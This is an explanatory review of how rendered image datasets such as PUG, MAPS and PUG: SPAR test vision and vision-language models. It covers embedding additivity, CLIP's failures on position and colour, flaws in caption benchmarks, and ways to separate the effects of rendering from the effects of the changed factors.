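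Across the three datasets, the trained models scored about 0.4 to 0.6 after whitening, and the untrained network scored 0.12 to 0.42. Training makes embeddings more additive, but much of their variation still doesn't fit a simple sum. The trained models' scores alone also overstate the effect of training, since the untrained network scores above zero.

The trained models differed more clearly from the untrained one in how well they separated factors. Uselis and colleagues measured the angle between the directions for different factors, such as background and texture. The average absolute cosine was about 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in the untrained one. When two directions are nearly at right angles (a cosine near 0), changing one factor has little effect on a simple classifier that predicts the other.

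Models with higher R² also identified the factors more accurately in combinations that their classifiers weren't trained on. This supports the idea that additive embeddings help with new combinations, but it doesn't prove that they cause the improvement. The team calculated R² only in the directions that those classifiers used, so better classifiers might raise a model's scores on both measures.

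### The same question with pasted photographs

Additivity between objects and backgrounds also appears outside rendered images. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects from photographs onto random photographed backgrounds to make 300,000 composites. They compared each composite's embedding with the sum of its object and background embeddings. Among models of similar size, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2.

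These figures aren't comparable with PUG's 0.78 because they compare whole embeddings rather than differences. A model's embeddings may also point in roughly the same direction, which raises the score even for unrelated pictures. For example, if every pair of embeddings had a cosine of 0.8, the sum of any two would have a cosine of about 0.84 with any third. Subtracting the average embedding first would make comparisons between models fairer.

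The additive structure has a practical use. Zaazou and Thomas averaged the embeddings of the same object on many backgrounds, which largely cancels what is specific to each background. They then trained the model to produce that average embedding for the object on any background. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land and water backgrounds, the model's accuracy on the hardest group exceeded 90%, even though the later classifier training used only birds on their usual kind of background.

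### A doughnut inside the network

An embedding usually comes from the end of a network, but rendered images can also be used to study earlier layers. Galella and colleagues used the strawberry images described earlier, in which only the background hue and the horizontal camera angle vary. They passed 5,000 of these images through each network and recorded the activations, the numbers that an intermediate layer produces. To plot the activations, they kept the 10 directions with the most variation, then reduced these to three dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. In several networks, the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

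The activations have this shape because both factors, hue and camera position, are circular. Hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. If the camera stays still while the hue makes a full circle, the final image is the same as the first, so the activations trace a closed loop. Moving the camera slightly gives a second loop close to the first. Once the camera has gone all the way around the strawberry, the loops have returned to the starting loop, and together they form the surface of a doughnut.

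Any network will produce this surface if small changes to the image cause small changes in the activations and no two settings give the same activations. The second condition is the important one, because if a layer discarded the hue, each loop would shrink to a point and leave a single ring for the camera angle. If it discarded both factors, only a point would remain. The doughnut shows that a layer still distinguishes hues and camera angles, but not that the network learned to do so, since raw pixels or a network with random weights could give the same shape.

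A doughnut shape is also weaker evidence of an orderly representation than a high equivariance score. In an additive representation, the hue loop has the same size and orientation at every camera angle, but a doughnut can form even if the loop twists or stretches as the camera moves, as long as the surface doesn't tear or pass through itself.

The evidence so far consists of plots for one strawberry. UMAP can distort distances, so the thickness of the doughnut and the size of its hole mean little. A firmer test would use persistent homology to count the loops and cavities in the original activations. An object that looks the same from all sides, such as a plain vase, would be a useful control. Its doughnut should collapse to a ring if the light and background don't reveal the camera's position.

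Galella and colleagues also propose using MAPS to study what affects a layer's activations. A researcher could fit an equation that predicts the activations from the nine scene settings, much as the team did for the decision margin. Other methods look for a concept such as "striped" by comparing a chosen set of photographs with random ones, but the striped objects may also share a background or a typical size. In MAPS, the settings vary almost independently, so the equation can separate their effects more reliably.

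## Can vision-language models report position and colour in rendered scenes?

In 2023, the best CLIP-type models could usually name an animal in a plain rendered scene, but they were close to chance at telling whether it was on the left or the right and at matching two animals with their colours. Newer multimodal models use a language model to answer questions about an image. Several of them can tell left from right perfectly in simple drawings, but a brief search found no published scores for such models on the same rendered scenes.

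### From an empty background to two coloured animals

If a model rejects the correct caption "an elephant on the left and a camel on the right in a desert", it may have confused left and right, or it may have missed the camel or the desert. To separate these causes, Bordes and colleagues built PUG: SPAR, which starts with an empty background and adds one requirement at a time.

In each test, the model has to pick the right caption for an image from a set that grows with each requirement:

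| What the caption has to name | Number of captions |
|---|---|
| Background | 10 |
| Background and one animal | 320 |
| Background, one animal and its position | 640 |
| Background and two animals | 5,120 |
| Background, two animals and their positions | 10,240 |

Ten backgrounds and 32 animals give 320 captions, and two positions, such as left and right, double that to 640. With two animals there are 10 × 32 × 32 = 10,240 captions if it matters which animal is where, and half as many if it doesn't. The last test replaces the positions with textures, so the model has to distinguish a blue elephant and a red camel from a red elephant and a blue camel.

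Comparing neighbouring tests shows where a model fails. If it recognises the animal but cannot identify its position, its score should halve when the caption also has to give the position.

### The best model in the plainest scene

Most of the models recognised the ten backgrounds, which look very different. To remove the effect of the background, Bordes and colleagues repeated the other tests on the salt flats alone, with captions that didn't mention the scene. The best model was OpenCLIP ViT-G/14, a large open-source version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images. The table compares its scores with those of a model that named the animals equally well but guessed everything else.

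| Detail added to the caption | Naming the animals only | Naming them with the detail | Expected from guessing the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, left or right | 94.5% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| One animal, bottom or top | 94.5% | 45.3% | 47.3% |
| Two animals, left and right | 81.0% | 42.1% | 40.5% |
| Two animals, bottom and top | 81.0% | 45.3% | 40.5% |
| Two animals, blue and red | 51.6% | 29.8% | 25.8% |
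| Two animals, grass and stone | 47.9% | 27.3% | 23.9% |

The left-right test with one animal has only 64 images, two for each animal. The model beats guessing by about three images, which could easily be chance. The tests with two animals have about a thousand images each, and the model beats guessing by about two to five percentage points. The larger leads are probably real, but all of them are too small to be useful in practice.

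Adding a second animal also reduced naming accuracy by more than independent errors would explain. If the model recognised each of two animals independently 94.5% of the time, it would name both correctly 89% of the time, but it did so only 81% of the time. With one blue or red animal it scored 84.4%, which would give 71% for two, but it scored 51.6%. The small original CLIP, ViT-B/32, fell from 57.8% for one untextured animal to 24.6% for two.

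The best score for naming one animal was 94.5% on the salt flats and 78% across all ten backgrounds. Bordes and colleagues conclude that these models are not robust to a change of background. That is a fair reading, but the 16-point gap probably overstates the effect a little. The captions for the ten backgrounds had to name the scene as well as the animal, so a model could lose points by getting only the scene wrong. The salt flats were also the easiest of the ten scenes, so moving an animal between two of the others may matter less.

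### A choice between two captions

A model choosing from hundreds of captions can go wrong in many ways, so Bordes and colleagues also gave each model just two captions, the right one and a hard negative, which is wrong only in the detail being tested. If the image shows an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, the hard negative swaps their positions. A model that guesses will score about 50%.

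| Detail being tested | Lowest of ten models | Highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| One animal, left or right | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| One animal, bottom or top | 50.5% | 66.9% |
| Two animals, left and right | 53.2% | 56.2% |
| Two animals, bottom and top | 51.2% | 60.3% |
| Two animals, blue and red | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Two animals, grass and stone | 49.9% | 57.3% |

The tests with one animal have 640 images, so a model that guesses would usually score between 46% and 54%. All ten models fall in that range for left and right. For bottom and top, four clearly exceed it, scoring from 56.6% to 66.9%. *PUG* concludes that none of the models really understands simple positions or colours, which is reasonable for scores this low, but some of the models did learn something about vertical position.

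The models may have inferred vertical position from the scenery. An animal at the top of the picture is more likely to be in front of the sky or a wall, while one at the bottom is in front of the ground. The left and right of a scene usually differ less. On the bare salt flats, the model that scored 66.9% did no better than guessing at vertical position. It named 91.4% of the animals there, but scored 45.3%, about half as much, when it also had to give bottom or top.

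NegCLIP did no better than the other models, although it is a version of CLIP further trained on captions with the words rearranged. It scored 48.9% on whether a single animal was on the left or right, and it had the lowest score of all ten models on both texture tests.

### Is the colour missing from the embedding?

In the texture tests, the blue or grass-covered animal always stands on the left, so a model might pass without using the colours if it matched the first animal in the caption with the left side of the picture. The scores are so low that few models can have gained much from this flaw, but it matters more for experiments that train on the images.

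*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) introduces a corrected version called PUG:SPARE, in which each texture appears on both sides. CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 51% of the time on the original images and 50% on the corrected ones, about what guessing would give.

CLIP's image embeddings nevertheless contained the colours. For each animal, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the animal's texture from the embedding of the whole picture. On PUG: SPAR, the probes were right 99% of the time for pairings of animals and textures kept out of training. The flaw could have helped the probes, since an elephant on the left can have only two of the four textures. But on the corrected images, which remove this shortcut and use eight textures, the probes were still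 right 95% of the time.

The 12.5% expected from guessing among eight textures is too low a baseline, because a probe can do fairly well even if an embedding only lists the colours and objects in the picture without linking them. To measure how well, Koishigarina and colleagues trained networks to produce such lists and then trained probes on the networks' embeddings. These probes reached 66% on images, compared with 96% for probes on CLIP's embeddings, so CLIP's embeddings seem to record which object has which colour.

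The problem is that the caption embeddings encode the same information differently, much as the two kinds of embedding moved in different directions when a single factor changed. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and learned one matrix to multiply the caption embeddings by. This raised accuracy on the two-caption test from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, compared with CLIP's 428 million.

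The correction needs training on captions with swapped colours, and it made CLIP slightly worse at naming single objects in photographs. It did not change CLIP's performance on a spatial test unless the training included spatial captions, so the result explains the failures on colour better than those on position.

### What rendered training images taught CLIP

Bordes and colleagues tried to teach CLIP about positions and attributes by training its ViT-B/32 version further on PUG: AR4T. They then tested it on SPAR and on ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark that uses photographs. For the SPAR scores in the table, the model chose between two captions.

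| Test | CLIP | After about 250,000 AR4T images | After 1 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, average of four parts | 57.3% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| SPAR, one animal, left or right | 49.8% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| SPAR, two animals, left and right | 54.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |

Training raised the ARO average by 8 points, and more images raised it further. On SPAR, the score for one animal improved by six images out of 640, and the score for two animals did not improve. Bordes and colleagues take this contrast as confirmation that ARO is unreliable.

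### How a model can pass ARO without looking

Two of ARO's four parts test word order. The model has to pick a photograph's real caption over four scrambled versions. One scrambled caption listed in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) begins "white a duck spreads its wings". Anyone who knows English can reject it without seeing the photograph. *Causal Graphical Models for Vision-Language Compositional Understanding* (2024) leaves out both parts for this reason. The two parts account for about 61% of the rise in the ARO average after training on AR4T.

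The other two parts test relations and attributes, and many of their wrong captions are absurd. Bordes and colleagues give the example of a caption in which the grass eats the horse. Another changes a striped zebra and a large tree into a large zebra and a striped tree. Bad grammar can also reveal which caption is wrong, as in "the trees is to the right of the bus". *SugarCrepe* (2023) reports that programs that judged only the plausibility or grammar of the captions were extremely successful on such benchmarks, and describes a rebuilt version.

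Left and right are an exception, because swapping two objects usually leaves an equally believable sentence. Models also fail on these items. The best model scored 52% on ARO's 15,482 left-right items, according to *What's left can't be right* (2023). These items make up about 65% of the relation part, but "to the left of" and "to the right of" together count for only about 4% of the score that Bordes and colleagues report, because it gives each of the 48 relations equal weight. A model could therefore improve a great deal on this score while still guessing left and right.

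Despite the contrast with SPAR, the training may have taught CLIP something about vertical position. Accuracy on the relations that ARO shares with AR4T rose from 55.5% to 75.2%. Six of the ten AR4T relations between two objects are vertical, such as "above" and "under", but Bordes and colleagues report only left and right on SPAR after the training.

The test with one animal was also unlike the training. AR4T has captions such as "Banana to the left of chair inside museum", but none that place a single object on the left of the picture. The test with two animals is fairer, but the training didn't help there either. To find out how much of the gain on ARO came from language alone, a researcher could rerun the trained and untrained models on ARO with a blank image in place of each photograph.

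### SyViC and Syn-CLIP

Cascante-Bonilla, Shehada and colleagues had already tried a similar approach with ThreeDWorld in *Going Beyond Nouns With Vision & Language Models Using Synthetic Data* (2023). Their dataset, SyViC, has 767,738 image-caption pairs, most of them from 1,680 simulated videos. Each scene contains up to eight objects and up to four people, who walk, sit or handle things. Several cameras film each scene, so the same objects appear in different arrangements. The software works out the relations between objects from their masks and their distances from the camera, then writes the captions by fixed rules.

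The team trained CLIP on these pairs to make Syn-CLIP. To preserve what CLIP had learned from photographs, they left its original weights fixed and trained small additions to them. They also changed the style of the rendered images to resemble real video and split captions that were too long for CLIP.

Syn-CLIP's ARO average was 67.1%, up from 57.2%, while its average over 21 ordinary recognition tasks fell by 0.8 points. The improvement was much smaller on Winoground, a test in which each item has two photographs and two captions made of the same words. Each caption is right for only one of the photographs, so a model can't pass by choosing the more plausible sentence. Syn-CLIP matched everything correctly in 9.5% of the 400 items, compared with 8.0% for CLIP, a gain of six items. A later analysis found only 171 of the items to be valid tests of this skill, and on those the gain was three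 items.

Randomising the objects' colours lowered the model's score on the attribute part of VL-Checklist, another caption test with photographs. The model scored 70.4% when Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues varied the objects' sizes and materials, but 66.0% when they also varied the colours, which is below the original CLIP's 67.5%. They suspect that oddly coloured objects taught the model false associations. AR4T, which has green bananas, may have the same drawback.

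*PUG* credits photorealism for AR4T nearly matching Syn-CLIP on ARO without the extra techniques. CLIP trained in the ordinary way did score higher with AR4T (65.4%) than with SyViC (62.8%). But Bordes and colleagues took AR4T's spatial relations from the list used in ARO, and many AR4T scenes come with a swapped counterpart. Either could explain the 2.6-point lead. A fair test of photorealism would render the same scenes, with the same captions, at two levels of quality. Syn-CLIP has no SPAR score because the model wasn't public when Bordes and colleagues ran their tests.

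### Newer multimodal models

CLIP compresses an image into one embedding before comparing it with a caption. Multimodal models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL turn the image into many vectors, roughly one per patch, and a language model processes these together with the question. The objects the language model compares can therefore depend on the question.

The closest recent test to SPAR is *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026). It tested ten multimodal models on flat pictures of two or three coloured shapes, asking, for example, whether one shape was to the left or right of another. Each question was paired with a version that swapped the shapes' places in the picture or their roles in the question. Either swap reverses the right answer, so a model that always says "left" would get half of the questions right but none of the pairs. Five of the ten models answered every question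 correctly.

This is a clear improvement on the CLIP models of 2023, which could only guess which side an animal was on, even when they recognised it. But a red circle on a flat picture is much easier to find than a crocodile in a museum, and adding a second object made it harder for the CLIP models to name the first.

The same models still made mistakes on What'sUp, a set of controlled photographs in which the same pair of objects appears in different arrangements. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, an older model, answered 88.9% of the questions correctly and got both answers right in 78.3% of the pairs with swapped objects. The lower figure mostly reflects the stricter scoring, since a model with independent errors would get both answers right in about 79% of pairs (0.889 × 0.889).

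Models do much worse on more varied photographs:

| Test | Type of model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialMQA (2025) | Best multimodal model tested | 48.1% | 98.4% |
| SpatiaLab (2026), open-ended questions | GPT-5-mini, the best tested | 40.9% | 64.9% |
| CompHall (2026), spatial questions | Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 40–51% | Not reported |

The SpatialMQA figures come from *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *SpatiaLab* (Hoque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) also covers depth, navigation and 3D geometry, so its scores reflect much more than left and right. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and none of these figures shows what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

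*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) introduces CompHall and includes the blank-image check that the ARO results lack. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33%. The three recent models were only 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate on the spatial questions with the real photograph than with a plain grey image. The questions about parts and wholes, such as whether the man is wearing the pants, were worse tests of vision, because the models answered 64–90% of them correctly from the grey image.

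Some errors on spatial questions may come from flaws in the benchmark. Software generated the questions from existing annotations, and nobody checked them. If a person stands to the left of a car and slightly above it in the picture, both "left" and "above" could be correct answers. In a rendered scene, the experimenter can avoid such cases by choosing where the objects go.

Chodavarapu also applied the idea behind AR4T to newer models, training three of them on CompHall's questions and hard negative answers. On the spatial questions of CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, LLaVA-NeXT rose from 62.8% to 85.9%, but Idefics2 and LLaVA-1.5 gained only 6.0 and 3.2 points. Training on other kinds of question helped much less or not at all, so the models did learn something from the spatial ones. But they gained at most about 3 points on true-or-false statements about spatial relations so, as with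 CLIP, a large gain on one benchmark did not guarantee a gain on another.

### Newer rendered tests

*SpaRRTa* (2026) uses scenes rendered in Unreal Engine 5 to test whether visual foundation models can distinguish front, back, left and right. It places the target object only where the direction is clear, which avoids borderline cases between "front" and "left". Some questions take the viewpoint of another object in the scene. If a car faces the camera, for example, a tree on the car's left is on the right of the picture. In SPAR, by contrast, left and right always refer to the picture.

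*PARSE* (2026) describes rendered scenes labelled to show which parts of two objects touch, such as the legs of a chair and the floor. Its developers trained a model on these scenes, and it was much better than the other models they tested at listing the objects in a picture and the relations between them.

PUG: SPAR is easily confused with SPAR-Bench, a separate benchmark described in *From Flatland to Space* (2025). SPAR-Bench has 7,207 questions on 20 tasks, including estimating depth and comparing distances, and some questions need several views of a scene. A SPAR-Bench score does not measure how well a model would do on the animals in PUG: SPAR.

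Testing a current multimodal model on PUG: SPAR would be straightforward, because the images come with a record of every animal, position and texture. A researcher could ask which of two animals is on the left, ask again with the names swapped, and count a pair only if both answers are correct. PUG:SPARE is the better choice for testing colour.

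## Are failures caused by the changed factor or by the rendering?

ResNet-50 does far worse on PUG: ImageNet's tilted objects than on ImageNet's photographs. The tilt may be only part of the cause, because the rendering, crude 3D models and unsuitable labels can also lower accuracy. A score on rendered images alone can't separate these causes.

### Photographs and renders of the same objects

A researcher could separate the effect of tilting from the effect of rendering by tilting the same objects in the same way in photographs and renders. In the invented example below, a researcher photographs 100 household objects, renders 3D scans of them, and tests a classifier on the photographs and the renders.

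| | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80% | 50% |
| Renders | 60% | 20% |

Most studies have only the 80% for ordinary photographs and the 20% for changed renders, a difference of 60 points. In the full table, rendering lowers the score by 20 points when the objects are upright, and turning them over lowers it by 30 points in photographs. The remaining 10 points are an interaction, which appears only when an object is both rendered and upside down. A researcher with only renders would estimate the effect of turning at 40 points instead of 30, but would still correctly conclude that turning lowers the score.

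If the renders showed a downloaded toaster instead of a scan of the photographed one, the difference between the rows would partly come from differences between the two toasters. The effect of a crude 3D asset could then be mistaken for an effect of rendering.

Wrong labels also shrink the differences between the four accuracies. If a quarter of the objects have labels that no sensible answer would match, each accuracy falls by about a quarter, so the effect of turning objects in photographs shrinks from 30 points to about 22.

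PUG: ImageNet and MAPS contain only renders, so they can't fill the top row of such a table. Gutbier's thesis reports accuracy on both nearly unchanged and changed renders, but its only scores on photographs come from ImageNet, which shows different objects. Kubric's scans of real household objects would suit this test well if a researcher could obtain and photograph the same objects.

### Is one correct answer per class enough?

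Bordes and colleagues considered whether rendering could explain the low scores on PUG: ImageNet. They calculated ResNet-101's accuracy on each of the 151 classes and found only three that it never recognised: submarine, shirt and loupe (a small magnifying glass). Because it labelled at least one image correctly in every other class, they assume that it can recognise those objects and that its failures on them are probably due to the changed factors.

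The class results vary too much for this argument to cover all of them.

| ResNet-101's accuracy | Number of classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 42 | Soccer ball 100%, pineapple 95.6%, umbrella 80.0% |
| 10% to 50% | 78 | Toaster 44.7%, cat 15.9% |
| Below 10% | 31 | Computer keyboard 2.5%, locomotive 0.3% |

The top row supports the team's view. A network trained on photographs labelled every soccer ball correctly, so Unreal Engine's rendering can't be an obstacle for every object.

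The bottom row doesn't support it. The locomotive's 0.31% is one correct answer in 320 images, and random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would get at least one of 320 right about 27% of the time. ResNet-101 doesn't guess at random, but networks can sometimes identify an object from its background alone, so a locomotive in PUG's train station might get the right label because of the station.

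Even if the one success is genuine, it doesn't explain the 319 failures. Changing the background may well have turned a correct answer into a wrong one for that locomotive. But the locomotives could also be so crude, or so unlike ImageNet's photographs, that the network recognises one only in unusually favourable surroundings. The low accuracy would then be mainly due to the asset or the rendering.

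The test also applies to whole classes, which have about five assets each. If ResNet-101 recognises one toaster once, the class passes, even if the network never recognises the others. Counting successes for each asset would be a better test, and anyone with the dataset could do it.

The published class scores seem to cover only the images in which the background changes. If so, they don't show whether the network ever recognised a given object after it was tilted or retextured. Five assets in 64 environments make exactly 320 images, and the other class scores also fit 64 images per asset, not the full 122. The match isn't perfect, because the class scores average about 35%, while *PUG* gives 32.8% for ResNet-101 on changed backgrounds.

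### Low scores with several possible causes

Some of the lowest scores may be due to labelling problems. ImageNet has no general label for frogs, only separate ones for bullfrogs, tree frogs and tailed frogs. It also has only specific labels for wolves, foxes and whales. ResNet-101 scored between 5% and 6.3% on all four animals. If the team accepted only one label for each, many of the answers marked wrong could be reasonable. The paper lists the classes under short names such as "Frog" and doesn't explain which answers counted as correct.

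The keyboards raise the same question. ResNet-101 recognised 44.9% of the typewriter keyboards but only 2.5% of the computer keyboards. It may have labelled many computer keyboards as typewriter keyboards, which would be a much smaller mistake than labelling them as pianos. A list of the wrong answers would show whether it did.

Accuracy was also low for long vehicles and structures, including the locomotive, the submarine (0%), the aircraft carrier (0.4%) and the bridge (0.9%). These objects may cover few pixels if their whole length has to fit in the picture. They also look the most out of place in a restaurant or a library, so the background could be the cause instead. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

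### Searching for a recognisable view

Galella and colleagues made a stricter check of the 2,618 meshes in MAPS. They looked for at least one view of each mesh that a network trained on photographs would label correctly. The renderer can't calculate which way to move the camera to raise the probability of the right label, so they used a trial-and-error method called CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy). For one mesh and one network, the search works like this:

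1. It picks a random value for each of the nine scene factors, such as camera distance and light power. Each factor is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. It draws a small batch of new scenes near that starting point and renders them.
3. The network calculates the probability of the right label for each image, and the search ranks the scenes by this probability.
4. The search moves its centre towards the best scenes. It also spreads the next batch more widely in directions that seem to help. If close views from slightly above did best, for example, more of the next scenes will be close and slightly above.
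5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the network's top answer is right for at least one image, or until it has tried 100 batches.

If a search fails, it restarts from another random point, up to ten times in all. Restarting helps because a search can get stuck among views that are better than their neighbours but still not good enough.

The paper gives the batch size as six, but the formula it quotes gives ten for nine factors (4 plus the whole-number part of 3 × ln 9). A search that failed ten times would have rendered 6,000 or 10,000 images, depending on which batch size is right. Most searches needed far fewer. With ViT-B/16, the median was seven batches, and 82.5% of the meshes needed only one run.

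AlexNet recognised 2,581 of the meshes (98.6%), ResNet-50 recognised 2,604 (99.5%) and ViT-B/16 recognised 2,605 (99.5%). All three networks failed to recognise the same five meshes. Most of these were long objects, including a bullet train, a steam locomotive and a chain, which filled very little of the picture even at the closest distance. When the team moved the camera closer than MAPS normally allows, ViT-B/16 recognised all five.

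Models fail on the locomotive in both datasets. This could be a coincidence, but the MAPS result makes it more plausible that size explains the failures on PUG's long objects. The result can't confirm that explanation, because the two teams scaled and framed their objects differently.

### How much the search establishes

The search covers every mesh, so a bad toaster can't pass just because another toaster is better. Passing is strong evidence that a network can recognise the mesh at all, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in ordinary views, because the search selects views where recognition succeeds.

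A network can recognise an object in one view and still fail in almost all others, as happened with the scarf. The team tested only meshes that had passed the search, so at least one of the three networks used in the search must have recognised each scarf in some view. Yet none of the 20 models tested later, which included those three, recognised a scarf in any of the 5,000 images sampled per mesh.

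The search could also find views in which the network labels a mesh correctly for an irrelevant reason. Galella and colleagues mention that other researchers have used CMA-ES to find scenes that make a network fail, so the method can exploit a network's peculiarities. A useful control would be to search for views that produce a wrong label, such as "radio" for a toaster, and measure how often the search succeeds. If it usually failed, the 99.5% would be more convincing.

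The search doesn't measure the rendering gap either. Suppose a network recognises a real clothes iron from most directions but the rendered one only from the side. The mesh would pass, and the later analysis would attribute the failures to camera angle, even though some would occur because the rendering makes the iron harder to recognise from other angles.

Galella and colleagues inspected the parts of each downloaded 3D model, removed display stands and background props, split files that contained several objects, and corrected wrong orientations by hand. This should reduce errors from bad assets, although people reviewed the meshes in standard pictures rather than in the random views that the vision models later received.

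Asking people to name the objects in those random views would help identify pictures that contain too little information. But people cope well with both the camera angles and the rendering, so we still couldn't tell which caused the model to fail on the other pictures, and we would need photographs to measure the rendering gap.

### Chess positions on a real board

In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) compared how multimodal models perform on rendered images and on photographs. Their software uses Blender to render chess and poker scenes while changing properties such as the number of objects, the blur or the camera distance. To check whether the results carry over to real images, they chose 80 rendered chess scenes, ten for each number of pieces from one to eight, and photographed the same positions on a real board.

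Eight models counted the pieces in both versions, with several wordings of the question. For each model, the team averaged the results for each number of pieces, which gave eight values for the renders and eight for the real scenes. The correlation between the two sets was above 0.99 for six models. It was 0.91 to 0.93 for Gemma3-4B and 0.64 to 0.75 for Gemma3-12B, depending on the type of correlation.

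Elsewhere, the paper gives the result as above 0.9 for six of the eight models, but going by the detailed figures, it would be seven. Either way, most of the models responded to the number of pieces in a similar way in both versions.

Unlike PUG and MAPS, this design changes the same factor in both real and rendered scenes. But a correlation measures whether two sets of values rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 90% in the photographs and from 100% to 30% in the renders, the correlation would still be 1, even though the renders would exaggerate the effect of extra pieces sevenfold.

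It's also unclear whether the team correlated averages of the models' predictions, as described in the main text, or averages of their accuracy, as described in the appendix. If the team used predicted counts, a high correlation would be almost inevitable, because any model that usually answers with a larger number when there are more pieces would give rising values for both versions.

One of the reported statistics makes this more likely. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the values, so with eight different values it can exceed 0.99 only if both sets have exactly the same order. Such a match would be unsurprising for predicted counts. For accuracies, it would mean that the eight levels had exactly the same order of difficulty in both versions for six models, although tied scores would make this easier. Arnould and colleagues also calculated correlations from individual images,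 which is a harder test, but they quote only the averaged results in the text.

The experiment is also narrow. A chessboard has a regular layout and a standard set of pieces, which makes it easier to reproduce in Blender than a furnished room. The task was counting, and the comparison didn't include changes to the background, texture or camera angle. The result is encouraging for rendered tests of counting, but it provides little evidence about whether tilting a toaster affects an ImageNet classifier in the same way in rendered and real images.

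### Making game images look more like photographs

Another approach is to change the realism of an image while keeping its contents the same. If ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 30 points between the salt flats and the museum in both the original renders and more realistic versions, the renders' appearance would be a less likely cause. Recent software for improving game images could make such tests easier.

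*A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (Pasios, 2026) combines two methods. One is FLUX.2-4B Klein, a general image editor that follows written instructions. Pasios instructed it to give the scene realistic materials and lighting without moving anything. The other is REGEN, a translation network trained on images from a driving simulator to make them look like photographs from either KITTI or Cityscapes, two collections of real street scenes.

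Pasios tested both methods on Virtual KITTI 2, a set of 2,126 Unity images that recreate five scenes from KITTI, and on 456 aerial images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. He measured realism with CMMD, which uses CLIP embeddings to compare a set of images with a set of photographs. Lower scores mean the two sets are more alike.

| Images | Virtual KITTI 2 compared with KITTI | Virtual KITTI 2 compared with Cityscapes | Grand Theft Auto V compared with KITTI | Grand Theft Auto V compared with Cityscapes |
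|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.734 | 4.805 | 6.321 | 6.333 |
| After FLUX.2 | 2.488 | 4.561 | 5.674 | 5.332 |
| After REGEN | 2.726 | 3.923 | 4.730 | 4.861 |
| After both | 1.781 | 3.751 | 3.956 | 4.326 |

Using both methods gave the best score in all four comparisons. REGEN alone did better than FLUX.2 alone in every comparison except the one between Virtual KITTI 2 and KITTI. Pasios concludes that matching the overall look of a particular collection matters more than improving shapes and materials. However, the comparison between Virtual KITTI 2 and KITTI is the fairest, because both sets show the same scenes. Comparing aerial images with street-level photographs is less fair, because the two would differ even if the aerial images were real.

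The lower score of 1.781 doesn't show how much of the gap remains, because there is no score for two sets of real photographs of similar scenes to compare it with.

### Checking that the contents stay the same

An image editor could remove a distant cyclist or turn a van into a car, which would make the original labels wrong. To check for this, Pasios ran existing vision models on the images before and after the changes and compared their answers with the original labels.

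Mask2Former, a network trained on Cityscapes photographs, labeled each pixel in Virtual KITTI 2 as road, car or another category. Its average overlap with the correct regions rose from 52.18% to 53.41% in the KITTI style and 55.94% in the Cityscapes style. For the aerial images, the object detector YOLO26m's precision score changed from 48.20% to 49.10% and 47.70%. If many objects had moved or disappeared, both networks' scores should have fallen sharply.

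These averages can hide smaller errors. A more realistic appearance may raise a model's score while missing objects lower it, so the average can stay the same even if objects have disappeared. A few missing pedestrians would also hardly affect the average if they covered only a small part of the images.

Making the images look more like the photographs that Mask2Former learned from raised its score by 3.76 points. That gain could be the part of its error that came from the rendered appearance, but other causes may account for the rest. Its score on the matching KITTI photographs would help show how much of the rendering gap remained, but Pasios used those photographs only to measure realism.

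In *HyPER-GAN*, Pasios and Nikolaidis (2026) try to prevent unwanted changes during training. Their network learns from game images paired with more realistic versions that an older method produced. The older method can add things that weren't in the game image, such as vegetation in the sky. This can happen when the real photographs contain more trees than the game images. While the older method is being trained, a second network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and it may do so by the number of trees. The generator then learns to add trees so that its images are classified as real.

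HyPER-GAN reduces this problem by comparing generated patches with similar patches from real photographs. During training, it cuts four square patches from each generated image and finds the closest match for each, so sky is usually compared with sky. The generator is trained to produce patches that resemble both the older method's version and the matched real patch. If the older method put leaves in the sky, comparison with the real patch discourages the generator from copying them.

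Pasios and Nikolaidis report that their method makes the images more realistic "without significantly compromising semantic consistency", which allows for some errors. It processes about 79 full-HD images a second on a powerful consumer graphics card, compared with 11 for REGEN. At that speed, it could process a dataset the size of PUG: ImageNet in less than 20 minutes, so speed wouldn't prevent such a test.

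The main difficulty would be preserving the experimental factors. Pasios's instructions to FLUX.2 include "real-world materials" and "natural color grading". Given the same instructions for PUG images, FLUX.2 might replace an elephant's grass texture with grey skin or turn red light white. The classifier would then do better because FLUX.2 had undone the change, not because the image was more realistic. FLUX.2 might also redraw a crude locomotive as a more typical one, which would fix the asset as well as the rendering.

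Both studies check categories and positions in scenes from driving or video games. A test on PUG would also have to check the colour of the light, the texture and the object's exact angle. Background, size and camera angle would be the best factors to start with, because an editor is less likely to undo changes to them.

### Which results are the most reliable?

The absolute accuracies are the least reliable results. ResNet-50's score on PUG's tilted objects, for example, doesn't estimate how often it would recognise a real toaster lying on its side. Galella and colleagues present MAPS as a way to compare sensitivity and state that it does not measure absolute robustness in real use.

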